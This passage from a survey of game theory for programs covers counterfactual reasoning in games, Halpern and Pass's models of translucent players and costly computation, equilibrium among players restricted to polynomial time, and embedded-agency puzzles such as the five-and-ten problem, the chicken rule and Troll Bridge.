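- A slip changes one machine's output. The other machine's output stays the same, so if both were going to cooperate, the machine that slips gets 4 instead of 3.
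- Replacing the program in one machine also leaves the other machine as it was. An owner who can do this secretly gains by installing a program that defects.
- A change in the source code from which both copies come leaves the match in place and changes both outputs. The comparison is between 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

Defenders of the standard view can answer that someone who chooses the source code for both machines is not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. That person is making an ordinary decision between two outcomes, and prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. This is a good answer for programmers and owners, who act before the machines run. It is less clear what to hold fixed for a program that works out its own action while it runs, because the alternatives it evaluates are neither slips nor replacements.

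Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, challenges the practice of holding other players' choices fixed, even when the players are human. He argues that before anyone has decided, there are no choices to hold fixed, and after everyone has decided, the player can no longer choose. He concludes that players who know each other's strategies would coordinate their choices, and that choosing independently makes sense only for players who don't know each other's strategies and act on belief. Selfish players may then cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they have suitable beliefs about how the other would respond.

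Stalnaker's distinction offers a reply to Frahm's argument. Holding player II's choice fixed means assuming that it doesn't depend on player I's, even if player II hasn't chosen yet. Two people who choose at the same moment in separate rooms satisfy this condition. Frahm's argument therefore requires some actual dependence between the choices, and knowing what the other player will do doesn't by itself create it.

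### Players whose decisions may leak

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Rafael Pass consider a dependence that does have a cause. Two firms decide in closed meetings whether to sue each other. A firm gains a small reward by suing and suffers a large penalty if the other firm sues. A decision to sue may leak, though, and the other firm would then sue as well. If the reward is r, the penalty is p and the probability of a leak is ε, a firm that switches from cooperating to suing expects a change of r − εp. It should cooperate if

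εp > r.

With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 100, a leak probability above 1% is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a defector has much less to lose and averages 4(1 − ε) + ε, or 4 − 3ε, so the leak probability must exceed 1/3. The other player needs no special motive to carry out the punishment, since defecting is also the better reply to a defector.

To generalize this, Halpern and Pass use a function f that takes the actual world, a player and an alternative strategy, and returns the world that would result if the player switched. The player's own strategy is rational if its average payoff is at least as high as the alternative's, with the others' strategies taken from the worlds that f returns. Those strategies can change when the player switches, whereas earlier work on counterfactuals in games, including Stalnaker's and Halpern's own, kept them the same. To compute the alternative's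 average payoff, Halpern and Pass apply f to each world and weight the result by the probability that the player assigned to the original world before switching.

If f always leaves the other players' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the usual conclusions return. If f is unrestricted, hardly anything is irrational. Halpern and Pass prove that common belief in rationality, extended to what players believe would happen if they switched strategies, then excludes a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Strategies that meet this condition once the first ones are removed are excluded too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can bring 3 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so cooperating is not excluded. In the three-move centipede, no strategy is excluded.

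In the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibria", a player similarly has a separate belief about the opponent for each action it might take. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* goes further than Halpern and Pass by assuming that all players, including the one who switches, are rational in every possible world.

One could object that if decisions can leak and opponents can respond, a leak is another move and belongs in the game tree. The opponent's strategy, which specifies what it does after a leak and what it does otherwise, would then stay fixed as usual. Halpern and Pass reply that this is hard to do, because the modeller would have to specify the probabilities of all possible leaks and how players respond to leaks about responses to leaks, which can continue without end. It is also unclear what it means to intend an action if a leak might change the plan. Their function lets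 them analyse the original finite game without settling these questions.

That is a reasonable defence when nobody knows how the leak works, as with a guilty look or a careless board member. But the simplicity also lets f represent almost any belief about how others would respond, including a player's belief that a copy of its program would always match that player's own choice. For machines, a leak often has a definite source, such as a known chance that the opponent will see the code. A modeller can then include the leak in the game and calculate the opponent's best response to it, instead of letting each player assume a response.

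## Testing off-path optimality when computation is costly

Subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium compare a player's action at each point with the alternatives, assuming that finding the best action is costless. If computation is costly, a machine that acts badly at some points may still be the best choice, because one that acted better there would cost more to run. To test behaviour at every point, a modeller must therefore decide which computation costs to count at each one.

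### Putting a price on thinking

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use Turing machines for this purpose. In their Bayesian machine game, each player has some private information, its type, and chooses a machine that takes the type as input and outputs an action. Besides the players, the available machines and the probabilities of the types, the game has two components:

- a complexity function for each player, which assigns a number to each combination of machine, input and random bits;
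- a payoff function u_i(t, a, c) for each player i, where t, a and c list everyone's types, actions and complexities.

Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the number of states, or the trouble of giving up a familiar machine. Rubinstein's model, in which each state lowers a player's payoff, is therefore a special case. Since payoffs may depend on the complexity of every player's machine, the model can also describe a player who only needs to be faster than a rival. Running a machine can lower a player's payoff, but finding the best one does not, because Halpern and Pass assume that players already know how each machine's complexity affects their payoffs.

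In one example, a player sees a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101, which has 31 digits. It can declare the number prime, declare it composite or play safe. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1,000 and playing safe 1. Testing the number costs 2, so testing and then answering correctly yields 0. Guessing is much worse, since about 3% of odd numbers of this size are prime and always answering "composite" would average about −27. The best machine therefore plays safe on every input, although a player who could calculate at no cost would test the number.

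If the number is prime, the best machine for that number prints "prime" immediately and earns 2. So playing safe is optimal on average but not for any single number. This can't happen in an ordinary Bayesian game, because a player with a better action for one type could switch to it for that type alone. Here, a machine that gave the right answer for each number would first have to work out whether the number is prime, which takes too much computation.

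The other example is rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a small penalty for randomising. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed action does at least as well as any randomisation and avoids the penalty, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed actions, at least one of them would gain by switching to the action that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium.

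The penalty need not be on randomness itself. Suppose that only steps after the first 10,000 of any computation reduce a player's payoff. A machine that tosses fair coins cannot choose each of three actions with probability exactly 1/3 in a limited number of tosses, because T tosses give only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^T. It can come extremely close by tossing twice, assigning an action to each of three results, and tossing twice more whenever the fourth comes up. Two such machines are almost in equilibrium, since neither player could gain more than a minute amount by changing machines. Halpern and Pass show that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising carries no penalty, there are finitely many types, the machines randomise over a finite set of deterministic ones, and a Turing machine can compute the game's probabilities and payoffs.

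The framework can also rationalise any strategy that a machine can carry out, because a modeller can set the computation costs of all the alternatives high enough to make that strategy optimal. Halpern and Pass accept this, and reply that people do keep to strategies they know to be inferior because changing is a nuisance. That is a fair description of people, but a prediction from such a model is then only as good as the evidence for the costs it assumes.

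### A player chooses what it will know

A player in a Bayesian game moves only once, but its machine may take many steps first. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, treat these steps as moves in an extensive game. The players choose their machines, the machines run, and the outputs become the players' actions. We can then ask at each step whether the player would prefer to run a different machine. For example, a player who has started a long calculation may learn enough halfway through to make the rest pointless.

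In this model, a player's machine determines its information sets, which are normally part of the description of the game. All the histories that leave player i's machine in state q form one information set, so by choosing a machine, a player also chooses which histories it will be able to tell apart. One machine may enter different states after reading 0 and after reading 1, while another with fewer states enters the same state in both cases. If extra states reduce utility enough, a player may sensibly choose the smaller machine and forget what it has read.

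Such a player has imperfect recall, meaning it does not remember everything it has done and observed. Kreps and Wilson defined sequential equilibrium only for players with perfect recall, so the definition needs to be modified before it applies here.

The first difficulty concerns beliefs, which Halpern and Pass attach to the machine's states. For each history in the information set of state q, a belief gives the probability that play goes through that history, given that the machine reaches q at some time. These probabilities can add up to more than 1, because a machine may return to a state more than once in a run. The probabilities of the histories at which it first enters the state must still add up to 1. For states that the machine never reaches, Halpern and Pass take limits of small trembles in its transitions, as Kreps and Wilson did with strategies.

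The reason for this rule appears in a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997, which Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, analyse in detail. A driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit. Leaving there is worth 4, leaving at the first exit 0, and missing both 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. If he leaves with probability x whenever he comes to an exit, his average payoff is

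4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 2x − 3x²,

which is highest at x = 1/3, where it is 4/3.

But the driver may reconsider when he comes to an exit. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. If he scales these probabilities to sum to 1, he believes that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. With those beliefs he would do better to leave with probability 2/3, so he wants to abandon the plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected. Halpern and Pass's rule avoids this by assessing a change of plan from the moment the driver first comes to an exit. That must be the first exit, and from there it is still best to leave with probability 1/3.

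Halpern and Pass's rule suits a player who reconsiders on first entering a state, but not a machine whose owner occasionally looks in at a random step and may replace it. Such an owner should use the shares, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge that some machine games would then have no equilibrium that survives reconsideration. They also show that the driver is not really inconsistent if the game itself includes the chance to reconsider. If that chance arises very rarely, the best plan is to leave with probability close to 1/3 normally and close to 2/3 when reconsidering.

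### Switching machines in the middle of a run

In this model, a player deviates by switching machines at a state. Halpern and Pass write (M, q, M′) for the machine that runs M until it reaches q and runs M′ from then on. The result must be a single machine that the game allows, which excludes some combinations. If M can pass through a state before reaching q, and M′ can use that state afterwards, the two must have the same instructions there. Otherwise the combined machine would need to store whether it had already switched.

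Player i's machine M_i passes the test at state q if, for every permitted M′_i,

U_i(M_i, M_−i | q, μ) ≥ U_i((M_i, q, M′_i), M_−i | q, μ),

where U_i is player i's average payoff, costs included, once its machine has reached q, and μ stands for the beliefs. In a sequential equilibrium, every player's machine passes at every one of its states.

The test has two versions. In the ex ante version, a player commits to a machine before the game and wants one that is optimal at every state. The player considers only switches that leave the machine's computational cost unchanged on runs that never reach q. In the interim version, the player reconsiders when its machine reaches q. It no longer cares what the new machine would have cost on other runs, so it considers every permitted switch.

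Another game of Piccione and Rubinstein's shows how the two come apart. Chance picks left or right with equal probability, and the player sees which. It can stop, for 2, or continue. If it continues, it forgets what it saw and has to choose L or R:

| Chance picks | Stop | Continue, then L | Continue, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop after left, and to continue and choose R after right, for an average payoff of 3. But once chance picks left, the player would rather continue and choose L, which gives 3 instead of 2. If it switched plans only after left, it would choose L after left and R after right, although it supposedly can't tell the two cases apart when it makes that choice. The ex ante test therefore forbids the switch. But a player who remembers switching does know which case it is in, so the information set no longer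 describes what it knows.

With machines, the switch is possible but has a price. Halpern and Pass give the player an input of 0 or 1, in place of left and right, and two machines. The simple machine stops on 0, and on 1 it gives the answer that pays 4. The larger machine does the same on 1 but has an extra state that lets it give the answer worth 3 on 0. It costs 0.75 whatever the input:

| | Payoff on input 0 | Payoff on input 1 | Average |
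|---|---|---|---|
| Simple machine | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Larger machine | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The simple machine is the better choice at the start. But once it has read a 0, the player would prefer the larger machine, which yields 2.25 instead of 2. The simple machine therefore fails the interim test. It passes the ex ante test because switching to the larger machine would also have raised the cost on input 1.

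The gap depends on the charge for the larger machine. Below 0.5, the player would choose that machine from the start, and above 1, the player would not want it even after reading a 0. Between these values, no machine passes the interim test.

The same conflict can arise when a player learns that its problem is easier than it might have been. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a player has to name the digit at a random position in a long string that has no shorter description. A machine that can answer for every position must store nearly the whole string, which is too much to be worthwhile, so the player gives up. But once the player reads the first digit of the position, it knows which half of the string it needs, and a machine that stores only that half is small enough to be worth using.

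### When the tests agree and when equilibria exist

A machine that passes the interim test also passes the ex ante test, because the ex ante test considers fewer switches. The two tests agree if costs are local, meaning that changing the machine at q never affects the cost of runs that avoid q. Running time and the memory used during a run are both local costs. If the player in the two-machine example lost the 0.75 only when the machine entered the extra state, the larger machine would average 3.125 and the player would choose it at the outset.

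The number of states is not local in general, but it is local if a player that switches machines must keep the same number of states. Halpern and Pass find this restriction reasonable if the states represent hardware and the transition rules represent software, since nobody can acquire new hardware in the middle of a calculation. Whether the tests agree therefore depends on what a player can change once its machine is running.

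Both tests cover the initial state, so a sequential equilibrium of either kind is also a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no Nash equilibrium when randomising lowers a player's payoff, so it has neither kind of sequential equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that a game with a Nash equilibrium also has an ex ante sequential equilibrium with the same outcomes if the players choose from finitely many machines. The proof changes what the machines do at states they never reach, which leaves the outcomes unchanged. With infinitely many machines, the same conclusion holds if adding states to a machine never raises a payoff and no player's payoff depends on the complexity of the others' machines.

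Interim equilibria are harder to guarantee. Local costs are enough, because an ex ante equilibrium is then an interim one as well.

### What happens to unreached states

The most important result for off-path choices concerns games in which each state in a player's machine lowers that player's payoff. As in Rubinstein's machine game, players then delete any state their machines never reach, so in a Nash equilibrium each machine reaches all its states with positive probability.

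Osborne's argument that a Nash equilibrium is already optimal at every point play reaches then applies to every state, because the ex ante test considers only switches that leave computation costs elsewhere unchanged. Every Nash equilibrium therefore passes that test, and the modeller can specify the players' beliefs without trembles.

A best-response machine can fail the test when extra states don't reduce the player's payoff. Suppose a player earns 1 for naming its type, which is always 0, and its machine has a separate state for type 1 in which it also outputs 0. The machine is a best response but fails the test at the state for type 1, which it never reaches. If keeping that state reduced the player's payoff, the player would have removed it.

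In an earlier version of *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2018), Halpern and Pass speculate that evolution could reconcile determinism with the feeling of free will by removing idle states from the programs that govern people's behaviour. People would then find at every conscious decision that they did not want to act differently. The journal version omits this argument. The argument would require evolution to have reached an equilibrium, and people do regret decisions.

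The theorem is about the states of a machine, however, and these need not correspond to the points of the game. Halpern and Pass show the difference with a game in which Alice moves first:

| Play | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays d | 1 | 1 |
| Alice plays c, Bob plays d | 0 | 0 |
| Alice plays c, Bob plays c | 3 | 3 |

Alice and Bob both playing d is a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on Bob playing d after c, which would lower his payoff by 3. Ordinary sequential equilibrium therefore rules it out. If Bob's machine outputs d without reading Alice's move, however, it has no state that depends on Alice having played c, so there is no state at which Bob would want to switch. The inefficient equilibrium then passes both tests.

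The inefficient equilibrium remains even when using more states lowers a player's payoff. The machine with the fewest states halts immediately and outputs nothing, which Halpern and Pass interpret as playing d. Two such machines again form an equilibrium that passes both tests. If an empty output meant c instead, the inefficient equilibrium would disappear. Bob would use the smallest machine whenever he expected Alice to play d, that machine would play c, and Alice would then do better to play c too. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the results depend on this kind of choice and leave open how best to translate an extensive game into a game between machines.

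So penalizing states removes threats that need a state of their own, but threats that a machine carries out without reading the other player's move can survive. A defender of the model could say that these threats are not empty. If Bob really has a machine that can't read Alice's move, it will play d after c, and Alice is right to expect that. But this doesn't explain why Bob would choose such a machine. He lacks a reason to choose a better one only because he is certain that Alice will play d. If Alice played c by mistake with probability ε, a machine that always played c would earn Bob 3ε more on average. With an extra penalty of 0.01 for that machine, he would switch if ε were above about 0.33%.

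The centipede game remains unresolved too. Suppose computation is free and player II's machine ignores its input and goes across with probability 1/4. Player I would average only 0.75 by going across, so it goes down, and player II's machine passes both tests. A machine that always goes down also passes both. Costly computation therefore solves the problem of idle states, but it mostly assumes away the problem of points in the game that no state registers.

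If idle states remain, the old dispute about mistakes arises again. Halpern and Pass's 2022 paper compares their definition with one by John Hillas and Dmitriy Kvasov, using a game with a single forgetful player. The player first chooses between L, which ends the game with a payoff of 2, and R. After R, it can either end the game with a payoff of 1 or continue to a second choice between L and R, which it cannot distinguish from the first. At the second choice, L gives 0 and R gives 1.5.

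The player plans to choose L but finds that it has chosen R. Under Halpern and Pass's definition, it treats this as a single mistake and expects to choose L next time, so it should take the payoff of 1. As Halpern and Pass understand Hillas and Kvasov's definition, the player concludes that its strategy chooses R, so it should continue, for an expected payoff of 1.5.

### Players limited to polynomial time

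A modeller can restrict players to machines that run in polynomial time, rather than reducing their payoffs when they compute more. The number of steps such a machine takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Cryptographers use this as their standard of feasible computation. An opponent with unlimited computing power could break most encryption, so cryptographers need an account of equilibrium among players with limited computing power.

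Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, explain why the usual test fails here. Their example uses a one-way permutation f, which rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A sender picks a string x and sends f(x). A guesser then names a string, winning 1 from the sender if it is x and losing 1 otherwise.

The guesser always wins with unlimited computation, but in polynomial time it can hardly do better than guess at random. Choosing at random is a computational Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time machine. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

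But random guessing is not optimal after any message if we allow the guesser to switch machines once the message is known. For any particular message f(x), a very small, fast machine with x built in can print x and win with certainty, although no single fast machine can do this for every message. The same difficulty arose with the prime number that a machine could declare prime without any calculation. Strict optimality after every history is therefore too strong a requirement, even for a good cryptographic protocol.

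A natural way to weaken the requirement is to compare the guesser's machine with each alternative over most messages, weighted by how likely they are. Gradwohl and colleagues show that this allows empty threats again. They add a special message, 0, to the game. If both players send 0, each gets 2, and if only one does, each gets −2. Otherwise the payoffs are as before.

Suppose both players choose at random among the strings other than 0. The sender then gets close to 1. These strategies pass the weakened test because the message 0 never occurs and so has no weight. But if the sender did send 0, the guesser would do best to answer with 0, and the sender would get 2. Only the guesser's empty threat to answer with something else deters the sender from sending 0.

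### Ruling out threats without requiring optimal play

Gradwohl and colleagues observe that suboptimal play is not always a threat, since the sender in the original game benefits from the guesser's inability to reverse f. They propose a "threat-free" Nash equilibrium, in which no player faces an empty threat anywhere in the game. They define empty threats by working back from the end of the game. A player faces one if some deviation would give it a higher overall payoff than its prescribed move, assuming in both cases that nobody carries out an empty threat afterwards.

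The challenger that stays out of the market in Osborne's entry game faces such a threat, and so does the sender in the game with the special message.

In two-player games of perfect information without ties, and without limits on computation, a threat-free equilibrium always has the same outcome as some subgame perfect equilibrium. The concept therefore supports the backward-induction outcome, but it does not support the backward-induction plan, because it leaves players more freedom off the path. For example, Binmore's equilibrium of the three-move centipede is threat-free. Player II's plan to go across with probability 1/3 is not optimal if player I would go down at the third move, but it is not a threat to player I, who would get 0 from going across if player II responded optimally.

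To apply this to limited players, Gradwohl and colleagues treat a protocol as a sequence of games with ever longer keys. For each key length and each tolerance ε, they admit only machines that break the encryption with probability at most ε. A machine with some answers built in may break short keys too often to be admitted, but any fixed polynomial-time machine becomes admissible once the keys are so long that its stored answers are of little use. Players choose their machines before the game and can't replace them when a particular message arrives. The test also covers all the messages in a round together, because many small threats might each fall within the tolerance but add up to a large one.

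The definition covers two players who take turns, and Gradwohl and colleagues extend it only partly to simultaneous moves. With more players, the definition would also have to account for collusion.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2015), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, instead start from a small finite game and ask when a cryptographic protocol represents it. In their example, player 1 seals one of two options in an envelope, player 2 picks one of the same two options, and player 1 then opens or destroys the envelope. Player 1 wins if it opens the envelope and the choices differ. Otherwise, player 2 wins.

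Players without envelopes can use a commitment scheme. Player 1 sends a coded string that fixes its choice, and later sends a key that reveals it. A player 2 with unlimited computing power could work out the choice from the string alone. Player 2 sees different strings for different choices, so an ordinary game tree would put those choices in different information sets. But the strings are "computationally indistinguishable", meaning that no polynomial-time machine can tell strings for one choice from strings for the other with more than a negligible advantage.

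Halpern and colleagues therefore let the small game determine which histories count as the same for a player. Their conditions for a protocol to represent the game imply that histories from the same information set of the small game are computationally indistinguishable in the protocol. This deals with the machine that has a built-in answer, which wins against one particular string but gains next to nothing when the comparison covers all the strings player 2 might have received. They also require strategies to be optimal only up to a negligible amount, because exact best responses may not exist. For any machine that tries to break the code, another may do slightly better by trying for longer.

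They prove that every sequential equilibrium of the small game corresponds to a computational sequential equilibrium of the protocol. A designer can then check the cryptography first and study the players' incentives in the small game, where nobody has to compute anything difficult. Unlike the threat-free concept, this approach works for any number of players and for games in which players don't see all earlier moves, but it requires a finite game that the protocol represents. Like ordinary sequential equilibrium, it also assumes that everyone follows the equilibrium after an unexpected move, no matter how likely it is that a faulty program made the move.

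## When a player reasons about its own program

The tests for costly computation compare machines from the outside, by swapping one for another. A program can also try to compare its alternatives while it runs, by working out what would follow from each output it might give. But a deterministic program will give only one of those outputs, and the statement that it gives any other is logically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. To evaluate the other outputs, the program needs logical counterfactuals.

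Formal logic and conditional probability cannot be used to work out what would happen if a program took an action that it does not take. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if a program does not do b, "if I do b, I get a million" and "if I do b, I get nothing" are both true. The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 if the program is certain that A is false.

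### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the difficulties that arise when a decision-maker is part of the world it reasons about. Their simplest example is a program, A, that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. A second program, U, represents the world and pays out whatever A takes. A has the source code of both. It spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

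"if A takes 5, it gets x, and if A takes 10, it gets y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

If the search is long enough, A takes 5 instead of 10, even though it seems that nothing should be able to show that 5 is better. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

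Löb's theorem applies to proof systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "the system can prove P". Then:

if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P, which means that P is true if the system proves it, only when it can also prove P. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that the system is consistent, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

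The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians construct much as Rubinstein constructed his self-recognising program:

1. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. Suppose S is provable. The system can check proofs, so it also proves that S is provable. Combined with S itself, this gives a proof of P. The system can follow this argument, so it proves □S → □P.
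3. By assumption it proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P.
4. This is just what S states, so the system has proved S.
5. It can therefore prove □S, and by step 3 it proves P.

To apply the theorem to the two bills, let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, it gets 5, and if A takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A then finds a proof, and since 5 is more than 0, it takes 5.
2. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
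3. A does not take 10, so the second half is true as well, because its premise is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. Anyone can check this from the two programs' code, and so can the proof system, which therefore proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. A finds the proof and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, although it contains no mistake. A takes 5, so "if A takes 10, it gets 0" is true as a material conditional. A longer search doesn't help, because it still finds the proof.

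Player I can have the same problem in the three-move centipede. Suppose player II's program always goes across, so player I could get 3 by going across and then down. Player I's program looks for a proof of "if I go down, I get 1, and if I go across, I get 0". If it finds one, it goes down, and otherwise it goes across and then down. The same five steps show that it goes down and gets 1. Requiring players to hold only true beliefs would not rule this out, as long as "if" has its logical meaning.

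### Search order and proof length

The program in the example treats its two actions differently, since it takes 5 if it finds a proof and 10 by default. A program that treated them alike would look for a provable payoff for each action and take the action with the higher payoff. Its choice would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs. If it tried short proofs first, it would soon prove that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10, and it would take 10.

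This works only while the correct proof is shorter than the spurious one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, shows how it can fail. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which a program acts as if it were choosing its whole policy in advance. Suppose the world program carries out a long calculation before it pays the 10. The correct proof has to work through that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it and stays about as short as before. If the calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the same spurious proof might lead the program to the right choice.

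In *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen points out that a spurious proof causes trouble only if the program can prove that it will find that proof before the correct one, so the program has to know its own search order. He studies programs that go through the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order. Their choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff they try first for each action. For example, a program that first tries a payoff of 5 for taking 5, and a payoff of 0 for taking 10, takes 5.

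To choose well whatever the true payoffs are, a program must try the highest possible payoff first for every action. If such a program could prove that it would not take 10, it could then prove anything about taking 10, including that it pays the maximum. The program would then take 10, which would make its earlier proof wrong. So if its proof system proves only true statements, the program can never prove that it will reject a particular action.

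Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could do more than guide a search. If "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not-B", he suggested, B is what would really happen if A were true. Sam Eisenstat refuted this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015). In his example, action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The program takes action 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that action 1 pays 10. Arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would presumably pay 10. But arithmetic proves that it would pay 0:

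1. Suppose the program takes action 1. Then it has found a proof that action 1 pays 10.
2. Arithmetic can also verify that the program takes action 1. It therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and so that arithmetic is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So the payoff is 0.

There is no proof that action 1 pays 10, so on Garrabrant's criterion the program would get 0. Eisenstat objects that step 1 reasons backwards, from the action to the proof search that caused it. Someone asking what an action would cause should change the action and leave its causes alone. Statisticians can do this with causal diagrams, but Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logic. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an amended conjecture, which he also refuted. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless builds a system of generalised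 probabilities on proof length, so that questions about impossible worlds at least have definite answers.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed blocking spurious proofs directly: if a program can prove that it will not take some action, it should take that action at once. Theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds the rule into a program with three steps:

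1. If the proof system proves that the program does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u for which the system proves "if the program takes a, it gets u".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

If the system proves only true statements, the first step never produces an action, because the program would then do something the system had proved it would not do. This also rules out the spurious proof about the bills. The system can prove from the world program's code that taking 10 pays 10. If it also proved that taking 10 pays 0, it could prove that the program does not take 10, and the first step would make the program take it. The program therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes 10. In Newcomb's problem, where a copy of the program serves as the genie's prediction, it takes only box B and gets $1 million.

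To get past step 1 of the rule, the program must establish that no proof exists, which ordinary programs cannot do in general. Slepnev therefore gives it an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement is provable. This differs from a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Without an oracle, the program has to stop searching at some maximum proof length, and Slepnev dislikes this because nothing in the decision problem determines the maximum.

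Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive even for a program with an oracle, because the program in effect sabotages its self-knowledge. He also doubts that a program able to rewrite itself would keep the rule. But his result on search order suggests that such programs have no alternative, since the only order that always works has the same effect as playing chicken.

### Trembling on purpose

A program can also assume that it sometimes trembles, meaning that it acts by mistake. If A has a small probability of taking the $10 by mistake, the probability of a payoff of 10 given that it takes the $10 is 1 instead of the undefined 0/0, so A can calculate that taking the $10 is better.

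A program's choice can depend on which mistake it imagines would make it deviate. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged their circuits, which would also make them insane and have many other bad consequences. If that is why they always go left, their reasoning has gone wrong, because they should treat going right as a slip and not as the act of a faulty program. Player II needed this distinction to interpret player I's move in the centipede game, and here player I needs it to choose its own move.

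A program can ensure that its errors are slips by producing them deliberately. In epsilon-exploration, it takes each action with some small probability ε and learns from the results. This provides the data that Osborne's challengers lack when they always stay out of the market. Exploration works only if the program cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. The program can prevent such predictions by switching to another action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

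Exploration shows what happens when a program does something unpredictably, which may differ from what would happen if it did so as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. Stealing once in a random experiment may do the applicant little harm, because the interviewer can't predict it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. The applicant could therefore learn from its experiments that stealing benefits it, even though an applicant whose code is written to steal won't get the job.

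Copies of the program cause a further problem. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested assuming that the program occasionally acts at random and letting the probability shrink to zero, much as Selten did. Slepnev replied that the copies' errors would have to be correlated. Suppose the program normally takes only box B in Newcomb's problem. If the copy inside the genie errs independently, box B is almost always full when the program takes both boxes, so the program gets $1,001,000 and taking both looks better. If the copies err together, taking both brings only $1,000. Slepnev thought correlated errors were unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

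### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a problem on which both playing chicken and exploration fail. He credits the problem mainly to Eisenstat. A program gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it doesn't cross. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the program gets −10.

In the first version, the dumb reason is that the program's proof system is inconsistent. The program takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, using a method that avoids the usual spurious proofs. Let P be the statement "if the program crosses, it gets −10".

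1. Suppose that P is provable and that the program crosses.
2. The program crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays at least 0. The system has then proved two different payoffs for crossing. It can also verify that the program crosses, so it is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the program gets −10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P, and the program stays where it is.

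Demski accepts the program's decision not to cross, because a program that acts only on proof cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. He objects to the reasoning, which makes the program certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

The second version also leads to a bad decision. The program now assigns probabilities and is certain of anything it can prove. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, which is called the chicken rule. Otherwise it crosses only if crossing has the higher average payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only when the program crosses because of the chicken rule. If P is provable, the program expects −10 from crossing, so it could cross only because of that rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So P again follows from its own provability, and the program stays. A sensible player would weigh a small risk of an explosion against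 a gain of 10, but this program is certain that the bridge would explode, so it stays even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion.

In Demski's version for programs that explore, the troll also punishes random crossings, and a similar argument applies in every round. One kind of learning program, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them, may cross safely for a long time and then stop for good once it finds the argument. A program that learns only from its payoffs is less vulnerable. It crosses, and keeps crossing, if its initial estimate of the payoff from crossing is high enough.

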